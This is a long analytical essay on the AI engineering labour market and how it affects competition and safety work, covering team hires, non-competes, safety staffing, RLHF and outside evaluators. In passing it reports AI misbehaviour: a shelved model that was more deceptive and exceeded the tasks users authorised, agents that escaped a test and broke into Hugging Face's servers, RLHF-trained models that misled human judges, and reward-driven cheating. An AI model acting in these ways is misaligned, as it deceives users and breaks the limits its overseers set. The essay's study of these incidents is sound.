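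Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was starting to examine whether companies used team hires to get around merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The next month, three senators urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to let large companies avoid the usual reviews by hiring a smaller competitor's top talent and taking a minority stake or a licence, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). By mid-2026, neither agency had brought a case over such a deal.

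The Justice Department has gone furthest with Nvidia and Groq, opening an investigation soon after the deal and sending Nvidia a formal request for information. It could seek fines if it finds wrongdoing, but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains why a case would be hard to prove. Antitrust law generally focuses on control, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Groq still exists, and its engineers are free to work elsewhere. The government would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger anyway.

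A deal can also be illegal even if nobody had to report it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the National Association of Attorneys General argues that this wording suits cases about start-ups because it covers future effects. In one Supreme Court case, a coal company's past output overstated its strength, since most of its remaining reserves were already committed to customers. By the same reasoning, a lab's low sales could understate its strength if it has a very good team. In 2023 an appeals court accepted that companies were competing to develop cancer tests even though only one had started to sell them, which would help a challenge to the purchase of a lab that hadn't released a model.

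Enforcers would still need evidence of what the start-up would have become, and waiting for that evidence can make the case harder. The FTC sued Meta years after Meta bought Instagram, citing an email in which Mark Zuckerberg allegedly wrote that "what we're really buying is time". The FTC lost at trial in 2025 and has appealed. The judge found that Meta by then competed with TikTok and YouTube. An AI market could change as much in a year or two.

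### Who gains and who loses

Defenders of team hires say the deals reward people for taking risks. Founders may be more willing to start an AI company, and investors to fund it, when they know that a larger company might pay for the team if the product fails. Nvidia's spokesperson made a broader version of this argument, calling Groq's story an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers.

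Team hires may also put engineers to better use. The CMA thought that Inflection would have struggled to win customers, so its staff could plausibly achieve more at a company with a popular product. A shortage of chips is a less convincing reason for such a move, since Inflection described its cluster as one of the largest in the world. Engineers can leave a struggling company individually without a deal, but a deal can keep the team together, which is valuable if its members work well as a group.

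A deal's structure affects who gets the money. Suppose a start-up's founders own 40%, its investors own 40% and other employees own 20%. If a larger company buys the start-up for $1 billion, the investors get $400 million. Now suppose the larger company spends the same amount on a team hire, with $300 million for a licence and $700 million in pay for the founders and a few engineers. If the start-up passes the whole licence fee on to its shareholders, the investors get $120 million. An employee whose shares would have brought $1 million in the sale gets $300,000. Investors often have the right to be paid first, which could leave that employee with nothing.

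Investors can at least bargain. Microsoft paid Inflection's shareholders, among others, for the waiver. Employees who don't get an offer have less power and stay at a company that has lost its leaders. Ferguson has said that companies turned to team hires partly because the previous administration was hostile to acquisitions. If so, making ordinary acquisitions easier might protect these employees better than banning team hires would, though it would do nothing for competition.

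Rivals and customers lose if the start-up would have become a strong competitor. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has pointed to research suggesting that companies can use talent acquisitions to neutralise young rivals. Engineers elsewhere may also lose, because they have one fewer possible employer. If a start-up would pay an engineer $3 million and the next best offer is $1 million, an incumbent has to pay about $3 million. Once the incumbent has absorbed the start-up, it can hire the next engineer with the same skills for little more than $1 million. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog cites a paper on this motive for acquisitions, *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* by Bar-Isaac and colleagues (monopsony means buyer power, here over labour). The effect on pay is probably weak for the best-known researchers, since several large companies bid for them. It could be stronger in a narrow specialism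 with only two or three employers.

### Contracts that delay a move

A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining or starting a competitor for a fixed time after leaving. California refuses to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees, so companies there can't use them to stop engineers from joining a rival. English courts will enforce one if it is no broader than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. London-based DeepMind reportedly makes some researchers wait up to a year before joining a competitor, and pays them during that time, an arrangement often called garden leave.

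The best open-weight model trails the leaders by only about three months, so after a year's garden leave, much of what a researcher knew about a specific recipe would be public or out of date. Their judgement and experience of large runs would keep more of their value. Garden leave therefore protects recipes quite well. It also makes it harder to found a company, because investors have to wait or back a team whose leader can't start yet.

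Studies of other industries find that non-competes reduce movement between employers. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it replaced an old law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, compared inventors there with inventors in states that still refused to enforce them. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers, especially specialists in narrow technical fields. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Locked In?*, found that mobility rose by 11% and new hires' pay by 4%.

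The effect on start-ups is more mixed. *Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) studied new companies that people founded in their former employer's industry, using law firms as a comparison because American courts don't enforce non-competes against lawyers. States with stricter enforcement had fewer of these new companies, but the ones that did appear were larger and more likely to survive. Strict enforcement may discourage mainly the weaker founders. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) found that when enforcement became stricter, established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more, presumably because they were less afraid that departing staff would take the results with them.

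The finding on mobility probably applies to AI, since frontier engineers are the kind of narrow specialists whom Michigan's change affected most. The wage results are harder to apply, because a 4% rise for ordinary technology workers gives little idea of the effect on someone with offers worth millions, and because DeepMind's researchers, unlike most people with a non-compete, are paid while they wait. The start-up results may exaggerate the effect on frontier labs, because few of the companies in those studies needed a giant cluster of chips. Ending non-competes in Britain would make it easier to leave DeepMind and found a lab, but the founders would still need money for compute. It might also help American companies with London offices more than British start-ups, because the American companies can make the largest offers.

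Companies can't solve the problem by agreeing not to hire each other's staff. The Commission issued its first decision against a labour-market cartel in 2025, and Goodwin warns technology companies that restricting hiring, or even sharing information about pay, carries antitrust risks.

### Secrets that people carry

Where non-competes don't work, companies rely on trade-secret law. An employee may take general skill and experience to a new job but not the old employer's confidential information.

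Apple's case against OpenAI is the most prominent recent example. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reports that Apple sued in federal court in northern California in July 2026. The defendants include OpenAI's hardware subsidiary and two former Apple employees, Tang Yew Tan and Chang Liu. Apple alleges that the defendants used stolen secrets to speed up work on OpenAI's planned consumer devices, and that the misconduct was institutional. OpenAI told Information Age (2026) that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets".

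Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, says in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees, as Apple describes, isn't illegal in California. But he says that if the employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, that is a problem for OpenAI.

The Apple case is about devices, so it may have little bearing on model training. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Engineer For Allegedly Taking Secrets To OpenAI* describes a closer one. xAI alleges that a former engineer, Xuechen Li, took confidential information about its Grok chatbot after accepting a job at OpenAI. The accusation is again that someone took information, which a court can investigate by looking for copied files. It's much harder to prove that an engineer skipped an experiment because they remembered it had failed at their last company.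 Much of the know-how behind large training runs is of this kind, so trade-secret suits probably do little to stop it from spreading. They can still deter a small company from hiring from a large one, because the small company may be unable to afford the lawsuit even if it would win.

### Limits on publishing

Companies can also keep knowledge in-house by publishing less. An embargo like DeepMind's stops competitors from learning a method from a published paper, at least for a while, but they can still hire someone who knows it.

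Secrecy therefore mostly hurts companies that can't afford to hire. If other developers had kept their methods secret, Arcee would have needed either more experiments or expensive recruits. Meta could have solved the same problem by hiring.

Secrecy hurts the company too, because researchers like to publish, and it may have contributed to DeepMind's losses of staff. If a researcher leaves because of an embargo, the company loses that person's other knowledge for the sake of protecting one paper. An embargo also works only while nobody else publishes the same idea. DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish detailed descriptions of many of their methods, which a newcomer can read without hiring anyone.

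## Judging the effect on safety work

Much of the know-how that makes a model useful also makes it behave well, so a shortage of experienced engineers matters for safety as well as for competition. Companies may employ too few people on safety, or move safety staff to product work. Regulators and independent evaluators need some of the same people and pay much less. But scarcity can also help, because an employer has good reason to listen to staff it can't easily replace.

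### Counting safety researchers

The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff did technical AI safety research in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and that another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The figure for each organisation is what the author calls "an intuitive guess", based on its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

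Only about 90 of the 600 worked at frontier companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The rest were at universities, non-profits, start-ups and government bodies. The total includes theorists who never train models, so it is a poor guide to how many people could build an alignment pipeline for a frontier model.

Readers of the analysis thought the numbers were too low. One believed that DeepMind's safety team alone had over 40 people, and another that dozens of organisations were missing. A third noticed that the author's new figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, as if each count had missed people who were only found later. This reader suggested that the 2025 count might likewise be 50% to 100% too low, which would put the true number between 900 and 1,200. The author replied that the new method assumes each organisation has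 always been its present size, which inflates the figures for earlier years.

The definition of safety work makes an even bigger difference. Olson's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), roughly estimates the number of safety staff at the leading companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat places roughly 200 of them at OpenAI, whereas the earlier analysis counted 15 there. A 13-fold increase within about a year is unlikely, so the two counts must cover different jobs. Mentat points out that Olson doesn't define "safety", and that the word can cover alignment research, policy, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

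The 3.4% is also a share of everyone on the payroll, including lawyers and salespeople. If half of the 11,000 had technical jobs, including all the safety staff, then safety staff would be 6.8% of technical staff.

Safety research may be growing more slowly than the rest of the field. The 2025 analysis found that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, and one reader estimated growth of 30% to 40% for AI research in general. If the general rate were 35%, the ratio of safety researchers to other researchers would fall by about 10% a year and halve in just over six years. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an unsigned blog post, cites OpenAI's plan to expand to 8,000 employees. If 200 of them worked on safety, they would make up 2.5% of the staff. Epoch AI found that hiring at the leading companies has grown most in technical jobs that help customers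 use AI.

Safety organisations do seem to lack experienced people. MATS, which trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the main constraint was a lack of senior researchers to supervise junior ones, which forces organisations to turn away promising candidates. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found a similar pattern in 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations in June 2026. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. The snapshot covers only advertised jobs and leaves out the frontier companies. Still, the finding about senior staff is more believable because it comes partly from MATS, whose own business is training newcomers.

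### Departures and missing teams

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune later reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised share.

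Leike complained about priorities and a shortage of chips, and hiring more engineers wouldn't have fixed either. That October, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for much more capable AI.

Departures don't necessarily reduce the total amount of safety work. Leike went to Anthropic within weeks to do similar research, and Lazzaro (2024) suggested in Fortune that distrust of OpenAI's leaders might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to recruit. When a researcher moves between frontier companies, the field keeps the expertise. But that person no longer works on making OpenAI's models safer, and OpenAI's users don't benefit much if Anthropic's models get safer.

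A company can also hire plenty of experienced engineers without building a safety team. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which had recruited from OpenAI and DeepMind and matched OpenAI's leading model a few months later. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall, and the best grade was Anthropic's C+. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so it may have done safety work that the experts couldn't see. But Mentat also cites reports that xAI's safety team had only two or three people.

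There is fairly good evidence that safety teams are small, but only weak evidence that a shortage of engineers keeps them small. The cases of Superalignment and xAI suggest that companies' choices matter at least as much.

### When safety and products need the same engineer

Those choices have an economic logic. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies tend to do too little safety research because the costs come up front and much of the benefit goes to others. The race for market share also draws spending towards other research. Suppose an engineer's safety work would be worth $B$ to society, the company would capture a fraction $\phi$ of that, and the same engineer could add $V$ to its products. The company will choose safety work only if

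$$\phi B > V$$

If $B$ is $20 million and the company captures a fifth of it, the company gains $4 million from safety work. An engineer who could add $10 million to its products will therefore work on products, even though the safety work would be worth twice as much to society. Scarcity makes this worse by raising $V$. If good engineers were plentiful, one more might add only $2 million to the products, and the company would gain more by assigning that person to safety.

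Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends requiring insurance, but the argument about spillovers applies to any research that rivals can copy. It applies less well to work that makes a model both safer and more profitable. Companies have plenty of reason to fund that work, and the dispute is about how much safety they get from it.

### Did RLHF make models safer or more useful?

RLHF began largely as safety research. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments of which of two short clips looked better. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Five years later, the same method helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT.

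Critics think it did more for business than for safety. ChatGPT drew heavy investment into AI and intensified competition between companies, which may have left less time to solve the harder problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has made a similar argument.

Christiano answered such criticisms in his January 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued, in part, that researchers can't get far with harder alignment problems until they have tried the simple solution, RLHF, and that more ambitious methods reuse its parts. For example, people struggle to judge a long technical answer, so a developer might train a second model to point out flaws in the answer. The developer would still need a way to train on people's judgements.

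Christiano also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He argued that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would have adopted RLHF soon anyway. Holding it back might only have hidden how capable the models were and made later progress more sudden. But Christiano conceded that RLHF research isn't automatically good for safety, and that people shouldn't treat progress on RLHF as progress on safety.

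OpenAI's results with InstructGPT give each side some support. People strongly preferred its answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method had little commercial importance. But part of that gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which Christiano expected companies to use anyway. There were also safety benefits, though they were smaller than the gain in preference.

Another criticism is that RLHF can hide faults. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. This shows that a rise in human approval can be misleading. It doesn't show that RLHF made models less safe overall, since the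 study covered only two kinds of task and people with more time might have done better.

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose safety research progresses at a rate $r$ until useful AI assistants exist, and $k$ times as fast afterwards, because researchers then have realistic systems to study. If RLHF brought assistants forward by $a$ months and dangerous systems forward by $b$ months, the change in the total safety research done before dangerous systems arrive is

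$$\Delta S = r\,\big[(k-1)\,a - k\,b\big]$$

With $k = 3$ and $a = 12$, researchers gain overall if $b$ is less than eight months. Christiano's argument implies that $k$ was well above one and that $b$ was small because RLHF was coming anyway, while Habryka's implies that $b$ was large because investment sped up the whole industry. Nobody can observe what would have happened without RLHF, so nobody is likely to learn $b$ or whether researchers gained overall.

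The dispute also shows why a count of safety staff can mislead. An engineer who spends a year on reward models may do more for safety than a colleague on a dedicated safety team, or may mostly help the company sell its product. It depends on which faults the engineer tries to fix and whether anyone can tell if the fixes worked.

### A release that failed its alignment tests

Poor alignment can also stop a company from selling a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

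OpenAI's decision is good evidence that alignment tests can delay a release, even at a company under heavy competitive pressure, but it doesn't show a staff shortage. The training method may have had a flaw that nobody knew how to fix, or OpenAI may have applied stricter standards than before. More engineers might have helped in either case, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows this.

The delay changes the calculation about where engineers should work. If a model can't go on sale until it passes alignment tests, the company captures more of the value of alignment work, and $\phi$ rises. But the company then has a reason to do only enough work to pass its own tests, so much depends on how good the tests are and who can overrule them. The Future of Life Institute's experts recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group.

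### What researchers can get from their employers

Engineers who are hard to replace can ask for more than money. In the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other companies has been challenging executives and shaping policy. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

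Most of the examples are political. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

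It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions follow from how quickly its technology is advancing. Executives also faced a political backlash and a series of safety incidents, which would have pushed them in the same direction. A source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

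Political donations offer some evidence that the disagreement goes beyond a few outspoken people. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that, through their donations, OpenAI employees had sided with Anthropic's position instead of their own leaders'. Employees who donate may not be typical, but giving money is a more serious commitment than posting online.

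Such concessions also cost a company little. Replacing a top engineer with someone slightly less good can cost a large company tens of millions of dollars a year, so supporting a state bill to keep the engineer could cost less than losing them. Delaying an important model for six months might cost billions, so the threat of a few resignations should be much less likely to bring about a delay. Curi reports no case in which pressure from staff stopped a release or changed how a company trained a model.

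Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company. This could protect safety if employees care more about it than the trustees do. But employees own stock, and many would gain a great deal if the company grew quickly.

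### The petition and the dismissals

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace, but doesn't ask for an immediate pause. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, contrasts the petition with the 2023 call for a pause, which Elon Musk backed but key staff at the leading companies did not.

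The petition is weaker evidence of pressure from rank-and-file employees than it appears from the number of signatories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed it, and both companies publicly endorsed it. Huxiu reports that some critics suspected established companies of trying to use regulation to their advantage. Even if every signatory were a researcher at one of the ten companies that Zeki Data tracks, they would make up less than 6% of those companies' research and advanced engineering staff.

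Meta is a better test of whether researchers can defy their employer. Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed the petition's approach on the same day, saying that predictions of doom and centralised control were more dangerous. Yet Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, had signed the petition. Perhaps Zhao could safely disagree in public because Meta would find a chief scientist so hard to replace.

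Neither the petition nor the companies' endorsements committed anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing, made three months later, to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work on its premises but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The Future of Life Institute had already reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The companies did this while researchers' pay, and presumably their bargaining power, was higher than ever.

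Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were accused of sharing confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said in a statement that a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

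The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate how the company's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

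Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three shared. Either way, high salaries and rare skills didn't protect them. Rare skills protect people most when losing them would hurt the company's main business. OpenAI may have found it easier to lose staff who worked on monitoring than someone who leads its largest training runs. The researchers also say the company's messages about the dismissals have made colleagues more afraid to raise concerns.

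When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there openly endorsed his criticism. Curi doesn't report that the practices changed as a result. So there is moderately good evidence, much of it from unnamed sources, that scarce researchers can influence a company's politics, but poor evidence that they can change how it builds models.

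### Evaluators outside the companies

Government bodies and independent evaluators are tiny compared with the companies they examine. The table gives rough guesses for 2025 from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| Body | What it is | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests advanced models | 75, of whom 50 are technical |
| European AI Office | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose models | 50 |
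| METR | Independent evaluator | 31 |
| Apollo Research | Independent evaluator | 19 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The UK institute's US counterpart | 10 |

The total is 185 people. Zeki counts 20,900 in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, over 110 times as many. Some of the guesses are probably too low. The European Commission has said its AI Office employs more than 125 people, although they include lawyers, economists and assistants.

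Public bodies find it hard to catch up because they pay much less. In its 2025 adverts for technical jobs, the UK institute put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. OpenAI's London office paid its employees an average of £2.3 million that year, about 16 times the top of that range. Most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while a typical researcher at a frontier company earns around $1 million. Most of the difference is stock, which neither a government nor a non-profit such as METR can offer.

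Some experienced people have taken these jobs anyway. Geoffrey Irving, who did early research on RLHF for language models at OpenAI, became chief scientist of the UK institute, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the US one in 2024. A few such people can guide a larger team of good software engineers and scientists, so governments don't need to match the companies' pay for everyone. But a small institute that depends on two or three experts would struggle if they left.

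Evaluators can do a lot without anyone who has trained a frontier model. They can check a company's published policies, as the Future of Life Institute's experts did across 37 indicators, or give a model dangerous requests and see how it responds. A biologist can judge whether the answers would help someone make a weapon. Testing gets harder when a fault is rare. If a model misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of tasks, the number of random tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

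$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Reliably finding a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 tests. Someone who knows how the model was trained may have a good idea where to look. For example, if the reward checked only the final answer, the model might have learned to cheat on the steps before it. If the fault appears once in every 100 tasks rewarded that way, about 300 tests would be enough.

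Experience also helps evaluators avoid false reassurance. A weak result may mean the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers didn't bring it out, as with the Qwen model whose maths score depended on the marking rules. To find out, evaluators may need to fine-tune the model themselves. They may also need to judge a company's claim that a fault came from one bad dataset and is now gone, which is difficult for anyone who has never traced such a fault.

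METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that outside experts can do this kind of work. METR published a detailed report in late August, about a month after OpenAI disclosed the incident. But METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and the later dispute over Korbak shows how much evaluators depend on employees who feel free to talk. Evaluators who work inside a company, as Anthropic plans to allow, could learn more, provided they understand what they see and can publish it.

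The gaps in numbers and pay clearly show that outside checks are weak, but nobody has measured how many faults evaluators miss because they lack experience training models. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in several models and comparing how many faults teams find with and without a member who has run large training jobs.

### Are a few employers easier to oversee?

If nearly all the engineers who can build frontier models work for a handful of companies, a regulator knows whom to watch. With 185 evaluators, 37 people could examine each of five companies, but fewer than four could examine each of fifty. A small number of companies can also agree on common standards more easily. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies want to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight.

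Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies should test each other's models, share incident reports and pool compute for safety work. Joint testing can catch problems that one company's staff would overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models on a small scale in 2025. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law deters companies from doing more, even where cooperation would probably be legal. Felstead wants the US government to clarify what the law allows.

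But joint testing can't catch a fault that everyone overlooks. Suppose a fraction $s$ of serious faults are invisible to anyone who uses the industry's usual methods, and each company's testers miss any other fault with probability $q$. If $n$ companies test independently, the chance that a fault escapes them all is

$$P = s + (1-s)\,q^n$$

With $q = 0.3$ and no shared blind spots, three companies together would miss only 2.7% of faults. If 10% of faults were invisible to all of them, they would miss 12.4%. Adding more companies with the same blind spots would never bring the figure below 10%.

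Nobody knows the value of $s$, but there are reasons to think it isn't zero. Frontier companies hire from each other and use similar methods. John Schulman, for example, worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Developers use the same popular programs, so the rounding differences that can ruin reinforcement learning could affect many of them at once. The Future of Life Institute's experts questioned two common approaches to safety, studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning, on the grounds that "detection is not prevention".

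Companies can share bad incentives as well as blind spots. The four that weakened their pledges to pause were all leading developers, and some gave competition as the reason. The advantage of having few employers is that a regulator could have dealt with all four at once, if it had the legal power and enough expertise to resist their arguments. Without such a regulator, concentration mainly makes it easier for the same mistake to spread.

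One way to reduce shared blind spots is to recruit evaluators who learned to train models outside frontier companies. The teams behind Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon have run large training jobs and published their data and methods, so their members could examine a frontier company's work. They have learned many of the same techniques from the same papers, and they haven't worked at the largest scale. But they have less reason to defend a frontier company's choices, and a public body has a better chance of affording them.

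## Enlarging the pool of people

Public bodies and new labs could hire experienced engineers more easily if there were more of them. Governments and funders can pay for degrees, fellowships or computing time, and a country can make it easier for trained people to immigrate. People learn very different things through these measures, and most of the measures give them nothing close to the experience of working on a large training run.

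### Degrees as a measure of supply

The usual evidence that education isn't keeping up is the *AI Talent Report*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in January 2025. It found that job advertisements for AI software work grew by an average of 31.7% a year from 2015 to 2022, while relevant bachelor's degrees grew by 8.2% a year, master's degrees by 8.5% and PhDs by 2.9%.

Demand probably grew faster than supply, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The Council also reports that advertisements asking for AI skills rose by 257% between 2015 and 2023, or only 17% a year. The Council's two figures can both be right only if advertisements fell by almost half in 2023 or if the two counts cover different jobs. The Council warns that advertisement and degree counts aren't directly comparable, so the growth rates can't show whether vacancies outnumbered graduates. Employers can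 also hire someone who studied machine learning ten years ago and now works at a bank.

The size of the pool also depends on which subjects are included. American universities awarded only 205 PhDs labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but 1,484 in computer science and thousands more in fields such as mathematics.

None of these degrees is good evidence that someone can handle a large training run. A student can finish a PhD in machine learning without using more than eight chips, while OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school. Methods also change faster than students graduate. The free course that Lambert and Timbers published in June 2026 covers four changes to DeepSeek's post-training recipe between December 2024 and April 2026. A PhD takes about five years, so its lasting benefit is mostly the ability to design an experiment and interpret the result.

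Large national programmes have the same limitation. India's programme includes training for over 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 PhD candidates, according to Interface. That could supply many good junior engineers, but they would still need an employer with a cluster.

### Fellowships

Fellowships are much quicker. MATS pairs its AI safety fellows with mentors from frontier companies and research groups. Its winter 2027 programme lasts 12 weeks, and some fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months. The programme pays $6,400 a month and offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for compute.

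There is no shortage of applicants. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, according to an analysis of MATS admissions, and about 600 reached mentor review. The programme is growing from two cohorts a year to three. In an appeal for 2026 funding, MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That now looks low for technical fellows, because one who used the whole winter compute budget would cost about $62,000 in compute and stipend alone.

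MATS had trained 446 fellows by early 2026 and says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Such figures can be uncertain. In a 2024 survey reported by Richards, 78% of the 72 alumni who answered were working on alignment (49% in a job or internship and 29% independently), but only 46% of alumni answered. If none of the others worked on alignment, the share among all alumni was 36%.

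It is even harder to tell how much the fellowship achieved, since people who beat 2,000 other applicants might have found good jobs anyway. In the 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with useful connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A fellowship may therefore do as much to help employers find talented people as to train those people. MATS admits in a September 2026 job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact is too qualitative. It could learn more by comparing the last applicants it accepted with those who just missed a place.

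Anthropic runs a similar programme, which began as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. Since early 2025 more than 200 people have taken part. Over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. Fellows don't need a PhD or any experience in machine learning.

The four-month fellowship pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for compute, so each fellow costs about $125,000 before benefits and mentors' time. If 35% stay, Anthropic spends roughly $360,000 on fellowships for each person it hires. An average employee costs it about that much every three and a half months, so the programme is a cheap way to recruit even if it teaches fellows very little.

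Fellows learn to run experiments, but mostly outside Anthropic's systems. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* explains that they primarily use open models and publicly available services. At $2 per chip-hour, a fellow's $60,000 compute budget buys 30,000 chip-hours, about a ninth of what Hugging Face used for SmolLM3's main run. A fellow could fine-tune many small models with that, but couldn't pre-train even a modest model like SmolLM3.

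Sometimes the job after a fellowship provides the missing experience. MATS lists two early alumni who went on to do pre-training work at Anthropic. The fellowship led them to a company where they could learn the work, though that company already had plenty of talent.

### Courses and rented clusters

Anyone can study post-training without a fellowship. According to Lambert and Timbers, it is well understood how to train a specialist model for one subject, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A beginner can start with a published recipe for maths, for instance, and leave the harder problem of combining specialist models until later.

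Beginners also need somewhere to practise. In October 2025 Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service that runs customers' training jobs on the company's cluster. The customer writes a short program on an ordinary computer and decides what data to use, how to score the answers and when to update the model. Tinker assigns the work to machines and handles hardware failures, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here* describes the service as giving low-level control without the usual trouble of managing chips.

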